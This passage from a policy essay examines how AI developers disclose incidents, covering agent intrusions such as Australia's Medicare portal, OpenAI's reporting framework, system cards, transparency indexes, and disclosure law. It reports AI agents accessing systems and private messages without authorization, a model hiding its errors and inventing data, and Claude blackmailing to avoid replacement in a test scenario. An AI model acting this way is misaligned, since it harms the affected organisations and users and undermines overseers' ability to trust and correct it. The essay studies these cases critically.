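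OpenAI was only partly responsible for the delay in telling the public. The documents show that ministerial staff worried the company would announce the breach before the government was ready. Services Australia's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement." The plan was reasonable while the agency was still looking for damage, but it also shows that officials wanted some control over when Australians found out.

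Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public on September 23 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long." But Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the agents' dealings with three other agencies, including the Victorian Department of Health, appeared "entirely normal."

OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to retrieve information from a Victorian health reporting system, and that a model had extracted hidden details from a database of bushfires in New South Wales. No individual medical or criminal records were involved, so Marles was probably right that the harm was small. But he had described the other contacts as normal before anyone had finished investigating them.

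On September 29 OpenAI apologised. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have notified the government more promptly. According to Business Standard, it also called its response "not good enough." Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that Albanese then described the company as constructive and open in its dealings since the breach became public. His change of tone within a week is some evidence that frankness repairs relationships. But he was a head of government who needed OpenAI's cooperation, and nobody measured whether ordinary Australians felt the same.

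### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's disclosures deserve the same scrutiny, particularly because its chief executive defends candour. On July 30 the company said that Claude models had breached three organisations during cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

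Anthropic made its first announcement nine days after OpenAI's, when OpenAI had already taken the worst of the publicity. The timing does not show whether Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's accident and published what it found, or already knew and waited for a better moment.

Meta also said in August that one of its models had reached real systems during pre-release testing. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that the three companies' incidents involved one outside contractor. If so, the incidents were less independent than they looked, and a fault in the contractor's arrangements may explain several of them. Sharing a contractor also makes it riskier for a developer to stay silent about an accident, because another customer's investigation can expose it.

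Google confirmed a case in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported their incidents months after they happened. Delay was therefore common across the industry, and OpenAI was not always the slowest.

By late autumn, there were similar complaints about products already in use. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* describes a Reuters review of Meta's internal posts, more than 24 of which reported unprompted actions by the company's Muse agent. One employee realised that the agent had read private messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta called these cases "isolated incidents."

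NewCore, which sells security for AI agents, reported that two of xAI's agents had tried 31 times in five days to get into its employees' accounts. The agents obtained no data. NewCore had a commercial reason to publicise this, but in both episodes the news came from people outside the company's leadership, and employees and customers can discover faults in a product much more easily than faults in a private test.

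A dozen states have since sued OpenAI. In a complaint dated November 17, California accused it of testing dangerous models without proper oversight and of misleading the public. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

### OpenAI's rules for reporting misbehaviour

On September 16, less than two weeks after the wiki story, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that developers did not intend. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent.

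Under the framework, employees can flag a possible incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. The company aims to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to news reports that an Australian official summarised in the released emails. Cases involving other organisations go into a separate category for more complex investigations. The company may publish before it has fixed or fully explained the problem.

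OpenAI released six reports with the framework. One described how models in training for GPT-5.6 Sol had written themselves notes to hide mistakes from users, including instructions to invent missing data. This closely resembles the dilemma of a developer that finds before a launch that its model conceals its errors. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* dates the discovery to July 9, 69 days before OpenAI published the report. By then OpenAI had already released the model. At least two of the other cases had gone unpublished for 114 days, since May 25.

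OpenAI's six reports did not include the Medicare intrusion. The company had good reason to hold it back on September 16, because Services Australia had taken the portal offline only the day before and was still checking for damage. OpenAI also warned, as CNA noted, that the reports did not reflect the full range or severity of the incidents its framework covers. The warning was honest, and it implied that there might be worse cases, which OpenAI did not describe.

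The framework improves on what came before mainly by setting deadlines. Its main weakness is that the staff who decide what to publish work for the company the reports may embarrass. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators.

### What a system card reports

Developers publish incident reports after something has gone wrong and system cards when they release a new model. A system card usually covers tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking, how often the model refuses harmful requests, and how it behaves under pressure.

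Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long and included some unwelcome findings. In one invented scenario, the model worked as an office assistant and read emails suggesting that another AI would replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When the replacement was described as sharing its values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84 per cent of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure is not an estimate of how often Claude would blackmail a real customer.

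Anthropic also reported in the card that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had tested an early version and advised against releasing it. Anthropic said it had since largely corrected the problem. Publishing that advice was a good example of candour, although readers still had to trust the company's statement about the final version.

OpenAI published a safety overview with GPT-6 Astra, its best model, in September 2026. Nolan reports that OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning substantially less useful for detecting misbehaviour than its predecessor's. Developers read this reasoning to find out what a model is trying to do. It is one of OpenAI's main safety tools, and after the Hugging Face attack the company had promised to monitor it more closely.

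Developers typically say little in these documents about where the training data came from or how much computing power they used. They choose the tests, run most of them and decide whether the results are good enough. Readers rarely see the raw transcripts.

Cards also do not cover models that a company keeps for its own staff. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the Medicare agent was also an internal model, so OpenAI's published cards contained nothing about either.

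### Late and missing cards

Companies have sometimes released a model before publishing its model card. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card about three weeks later. It told TechCrunch that the early release was experimental. That excuse would be stronger if Google had limited the experiment to a few testers instead of opening it to the public. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking an international commitment to be open about safety testing.

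OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesman told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and so did not need one. This is reasonable if a weaker model adds no new danger, but the company itself decides which models count as frontier models.

xAI took longer. It launched Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, and published a model card on August 20. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch without safety documentation "reckless," while conceding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had faults in their own practices. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. If so, the tests may have made the model safer, but for six weeks the public had only his word that they had taken place.

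### Two indexes of disclosure and safety

Two groups publish scores that let readers compare companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them, with a point for each indicator on which a company discloses enough. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports and gathered public information about those that did not.

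The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an edition of its AI Safety Index in the same month, December 2025. The institute collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing a catastrophe. Independent experts then graded eight companies on the American scale, from A (about four points) to F (zero). These are the results for the seven companies that appear in both.

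| Company | Transparency index, out of 100 | Safety index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.67) |
| Google | 41 | C (2.08) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ (2.31) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D (1.02) |
| Meta | 31 | D (1.10) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− (0.98) |
| xAI | 14 | D (1.17) |

Anthropic ranked first of the seven companies in both assessments, but it disclosed fewer than half of what the transparency index looked for. IBM, which does not compete to build the most capable models, scored 95 on that index, so a company that sells AI can evidently disclose nearly everything the index looks for. IBM may risk less by doing so, because its rivals have less to learn from it.

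The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, partly because the researchers added new indicators to the index and scored several companies for the first time. Meta's fall from 60 to 31 seems too large for the new indicators to explain entirely.

After the transparency index's first edition in 2023, researchers who work on openly released models argued in EleutherAI's *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* that many of its indicators suited companies selling a product. They thought it unfair that a group that had published its model, code and data lost points for lacking a corporate usage policy. The index is also hard to use as a measure of risk disclosure. An indicator about energy use counts as much as one about dangerous abilities, so a company could gain ten points without telling the public anything about the hazards.

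The safety index deals more directly with risk but depends more on judgement, since two experts can read the same policy and grade it differently. The institute also organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a moratorium, and its reviewers have included David Krueger, who wants an indefinite moratorium. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophe, as one would expect from reviewers who think no adequate plan exists. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence suggests that the low grade was fair in at least one case.

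Both indexes rely heavily on what companies publish or choose to tell the graders. OpenAI came second for safety in December 2025, seven months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. The graders could not have known that staff would dismiss an alarm in June. Graders can credit a company for a good monitoring policy, but only someone with access to the company can find out whether the staff follow it.

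### OpenAI's economic research

Companies also study AI's effect on jobs, and they can withhold those results just as they can withhold a failed test. WIRED reported in December 2025 that, according to four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. At least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm."

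OpenAI denied that its research had lost its rigour. A spokesman said the team helped the public understand how AI was shaping the economy, including where disruption might arise. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had also replied to the concerns in an internal message. He wrote that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects but, as a leading builder of AI, should take responsibility for outcomes and "build solutions" as well as publish research on problems.

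Kwon's argument explains why a company might do more than research, but not why it would publish less, since a government needs to know the size of a problem before it can judge a solution. In 2023, OpenAI had helped write a well-known paper estimating that AI could affect at least a tenth of the tasks done by about 80 per cent of American workers.

None of this proves that OpenAI suppressed a particular finding. WIRED's sources described a change in attitude but did not produce an unpublished study that outsiders could read. Research teams also reject papers for being weak or unfinished, and an economist whose paper was rejected only because an editor thought its method was bad may suspect politics.

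The accusation still matters for judging what OpenAI's leaders say about work. Sam Altman gave no figures when he offered reassurance about entry-level office jobs in May 2026, and he would have been easier to believe if OpenAI routinely published unwelcome economic results. Anthropic should face the reverse test, because its chief executive has predicted heavy job losses and the company might be tempted to hold back research showing that the losses are small.

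### Which disclosures were voluntary

OpenAI's email to Services Australia is the clearest case of a company voluntarily disclosing an intrusion. OpenAI found the problem in its own records, and the agency apparently had not noticed it. The disclosure led to a government taskforce and questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. The email is hard to explain as advertising. OpenAI also volunteered information about its staff's mistake in June and its difficulty monitoring Astra, and Anthropic volunteered its blackmail results.

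OpenAI's admissions about the wiki and RubyGems followed reports by outsiders, as did Google's. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face came after the victim had gone to law enforcement. Its six September reports described cases that outsiders had not exposed, but it published them while under heavy criticism for secrecy. Anthropic's and Meta's announcements are also hard to classify, because a rival's accident had already pressured both companies to check their records and say what they found.

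Frontier developers sometimes disclose damaging information that they could have kept to themselves, but they have been much less reliable about disclosing it promptly. Amodei's general claim that honesty is right sets no deadline for disclosure, and in several of these cases the delay caused most of the damage to the company's reputation.

This record includes only incidents that a company has disclosed. A developer that reports none may have had none, failed to look for them or kept quiet. OpenAI has the longest list partly because it searched billions of runs and published some of the results, so ranking companies by the number of incidents they admit would reward those that never searched.

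An evaluator with access to a developer's confidential list of incidents could estimate the total number of incidents in much the same way that biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose the developer's list contains 20 incidents, and outside researchers independently find five, four of which are on it. The developer seems to know about four-fifths of its incidents, so the total is probably about 25. The true number could well be higher, because outsiders tend to find conspicuous cases like the wiki, which the developer is also more likely to have noticed.

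The evaluator could then compare the list with what the company had published. If only six of the 20 incidents were public, the company would have to explain why it had not disclosed the other 14.

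## What the law already requires

Since January 1, 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish some of what they know about catastrophic risk. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Older laws on products and shares also require companies to give warnings. But each law covers only part of what a developer knows, and several require disclosure to regulators or investors instead of the public.

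### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. Smaller companies must still publish a simpler report, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. When it releases a model, it must also publish the results of its risk assessments and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a company can do this in a system card. The law therefore mostly requires what developers already do, but it adds a deadline. In 2025, Google and xAI published system cards weeks after releasing their models. A large developer that did so today would probably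 be breaking the law if the model was above the threshold.

The statute, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. This definition excludes most faults and all forecasts about jobs. If a developer discovers a week before launch that its model hides its own mistakes from users, SB 53 does not require it to publish the finding unless the fault could contribute to a disaster on that scale.

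SB 53 also restricts what companies say voluntarily. A frontier developer "shall not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also must not mislead people about whether it is following its own framework. The law exempts statements that are, in the words of the Assembly's analysis, "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances." A statement must meet both conditions, so a baseless reassurance is not exempt even if the executive who makes it sincerely believes it.

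The ban covers exaggerating a risk as well as playing it down. A company that called a model catastrophically dangerous to impress customers, knowing that it was not, would break the same rule as one that hid a danger. The most serious charge of fear-based marketing, that a company deliberately exaggerates danger, is therefore now an accusation of breaking the law. To prove that Anthropic broke the law in what it said about Mythos, California's attorney general would have to show that the company lacked either good faith or reasonable grounds for its claims, and Altman's joke about bomb shelters is not evidence of either.

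Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, lists the kinds of incident that count, including a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

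Most of the intrusions that developers admitted in 2026 probably fell outside these categories. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal injured nobody. The attack on Hugging Face might count as deception, but only if it materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether it did. Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little about it. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

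The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power to investigate, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections give the signatories of the 2024 "right to warn" letter part of what they wanted, but they do not cover a researcher who goes to a newspaper.

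A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must normally keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information it removed and why, so readers can at least tell whether the company says it is protecting the public or its own business interests.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, after legislators cut the maximum from $10 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, which works out to about $1 million every 16 minutes. The publicity around a fine of that size would deter a large developer more than the fine itself.

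### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The original maximum penalties were $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million, and the amended act follows California's law closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

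New York sets a tighter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new state office. IRMI, which publishes guidance on insurance and risk, notes that members of the public can report incidents too. That could help outside researchers like the pair who found OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. But people harmed by a model cannot sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

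The EU's AI Act covers more models because its threshold is a tenth of the American one. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must test such a model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but the Act still binds both.

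Companies that follow the code give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it in Europe. They have between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type. They must publish only summaries, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

| Law | What the public sees | What a regulator receives | Independent assessor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
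| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new model | Critical incidents within 15 days; assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework; report on each new model | Critical incidents within 72 hours | Optional |
| EU AI Act and code | Summaries, where useful for safety | Full report before release; serious incidents within two to 15 days | Normally required by the code |

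The European approach gives more information to officials who can act on it, but leaves the public more dependent on them, as with OpenAI's report on the wiki. The Commission can also fine companies much more, up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue in the previous year. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to figures Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so its maximum fine for a violation in 2026 is about $138 million.

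The American laws may not last, because a White House executive order described by IAPP aims to limit state AI laws through federal lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. The dispute affects every state measure on frontier AI, including Illinois' SB 315. The federal government has so far offered the voluntary accord of September 2026 instead, which Donald Trump called "morally" binding.

### Warnings on products

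Manufacturers had a legal duty to warn long before anyone wrote a law on AI. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats a product as defective if reasonable warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks and the lack of those warnings makes it unsafe. This duty can apply even when fewer than 50 people are at risk. If a developer knew that its model hid mistakes from nurses who used it to check doses, the developer would have good reason to warn the hospital, even though SB 53 might not require it to tell anyone.

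These rules apply only if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product. Judges developed them for physical goods, and AI companies have argued that a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product claims against Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the question. The EU has removed the doubt for its members by rewriting its product liability directive to include software. Members have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law.

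A warning does not excuse a dangerous design if the manufacturer could reasonably have made the product safer. Critics such as Coxon likewise argue that telling people is not enough. But a court can usually act only after an injury, and only if the victim can show what caused it. The patients in Hansson's chemical example would have no case because they could never trace the cause of their cancers.

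### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing the material factors that make the investment risky. Investors can sue if the prospectus makes a false statement or leaves out a material fact they needed, and they do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For uncertain events, the US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should consider both the probability of the event and its magnitude. But a shareholder can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Suppose a developer's model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an accident that kills 10,000 people and bankrupts the company. Someone who paid $83 for a share has an expected loss of about eight cents, while the expected number of deaths is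 ten. If the accident would kill ten million people instead, the expected number of deaths rises to 10,000, but the shareholder's expected loss is still about eight cents.

Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. OpenAI has not published a prospectus. It does not plan to go public until 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*.

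Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta used. The length is weak evidence of candour. Companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before going public, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies stock-market listings, told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Omitting a risk can lead to a lawsuit, so companies' lawyers have every reason to add more.

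Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without enough safeguards. It warned that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation, and that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." It typically presented these dangers as threats to its business. For example, it said an accident involving any company's frontier model could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation.

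Customers who read Anthropic's system cards had already seen much of this, sometimes in more detail. The card for Claude Opus 4 gave the rate of blackmail in one test, which is more informative than warning that blackmail could happen. But most Claude users never open the card and instead see a short notice that Claude can make mistakes. Cleaveland and Newman found the same gap at OpenAI.

International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic said in its filing that the damages from a catastrophe could be too large to insure. Anthropic warned shareholders that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient." People harmed by an accident, including those who never use Claude, would have more reason to worry about that than shareholders, because they might never receive full compensation.

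Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic toned down its public warnings in its filing for investors. He complains that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated controlling the company's models as an ordinary technical problem. Evan Hubinger had been much blunter about extinction in September. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to build better AI. Amodei, the company's chief executive, had named the same process as a reason for the industry to slow down.

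The prospectus's warnings of catastrophe did not stop Anthropic from raising a lot of money. It sold its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported proceeds of $81.3 billion. Nobody knows what price a less alarming prospectus would have brought, and many buyers may have treated the warnings as legal routine.

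Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) objects that securities law makes a company warn its investors, but "nobody asked the rest of us." Anyone can read the filing for free, so the rest of the public received the warning too. The stronger part of the objection is that investors can decline the risk by not buying shares, while other people cannot decline it. The warning was also not officially checked, since the prospectus states that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents.

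### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It had opened the inquiry that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. An official said the agency was looking into unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, as The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports.

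The FTC has since subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An unnamed source said the agency also planned to seek testimony from the companies' top executives. The FTC has not announced finding a violation by either company.

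The inquiry could matter to the dispute between Baker and Amodei because it includes a request for marketing materials. The FTC treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The agency does not have to prove intent, and good faith is not a defense, although it sometimes is under SB 53. An upbeat advertisement that gave consumers a false idea of a product's safety could therefore be unlawful, as could a frightening one that exaggerated what the product can do.

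### Can governments compel frankness?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts have usually let the government require companies to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertisements for their products. They are much more suspicious of laws that make a company express an opinion or take a side in a dispute.

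A case about the weedkiller glyphosate suggests that there may be limits on a state's power to require warnings about disputed risks. California requires businesses to warn customers about chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer, and it listed glyphosate after an international agency classified it as a probable cause. Most other regulators disagreed. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that California could not compel the warning because it was controversial. In 2024 the same court sided with the social media company X in its challenge to a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation.

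By that reasoning, a law that made every developer warn customers of human extinction would probably fail, since experts such as LeCun reject the premise. Requiring developers to publish how often a safeguard failed would have a better chance, because the failure rate is a fact about their own product. Developers also have a stronger moral duty to disclose test results than forecasts, so this limit would mostly protect them from having to make the disclosures they have the weakest duty to volunteer.

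SB 53 lets each developer write its own safety framework and requires it to report on its own assessments of catastrophic risk, so no developer has to endorse the state's view of AI. But those assessments involve judgement as well as measurement, and a company could argue that the state is forcing it to offer an opinion on a disputed subject.

The ban on false statements can be hard to apply to an executive's interview about AI. Governments can punish misleading claims about a product, but political speech has strong protection, and an interview can be both. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's supreme court treated Nike's public defence of its factories as commercial speech, partly because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. By that reasoning, a statement about Claude's safeguards would probably count as commercial speech, but a prediction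 about the future of civilisation might not.

A lawful requirement can still produce documents that nobody learns from. California's cancer warnings are the usual example, because businesses put them on so many products and buildings that customers stopped noticing them. An AI company could likewise satisfy the law by publishing a vague framework and following it, without making anyone safer. Defenders of disclosure can reply that American mines became safer after operators had to report their safety records. But mines had to report specific violations, which outsiders could count and compare, while an AI developer that writes its own framework can choose promises that are easy to keep.

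Legal requirements may also make companies less frank. A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the safest way to avoid making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk is to not discuss the risk in interviews or online. The concern is reasonable, because if SB 53 had been in force in 2023, a cautious lawyer might have advised Amodei, Altman and Hassabis not to sign the statement on extinction.

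The exemption for reasonable statements in good faith should protect most honest warnings, and Amodei and Hubinger were both outspoken in September 2026, when the law had been in force for months. Large developers also cannot stay completely silent, because they must publish their frameworks and reports. But lawyers review those documents too, and Mowshowitz's complaint about the prospectus suggests that they soften the wording. Lawmakers can limit this by requiring figures, because a lawyer can soften an adjective more easily than a failure rate of 8 per cent.
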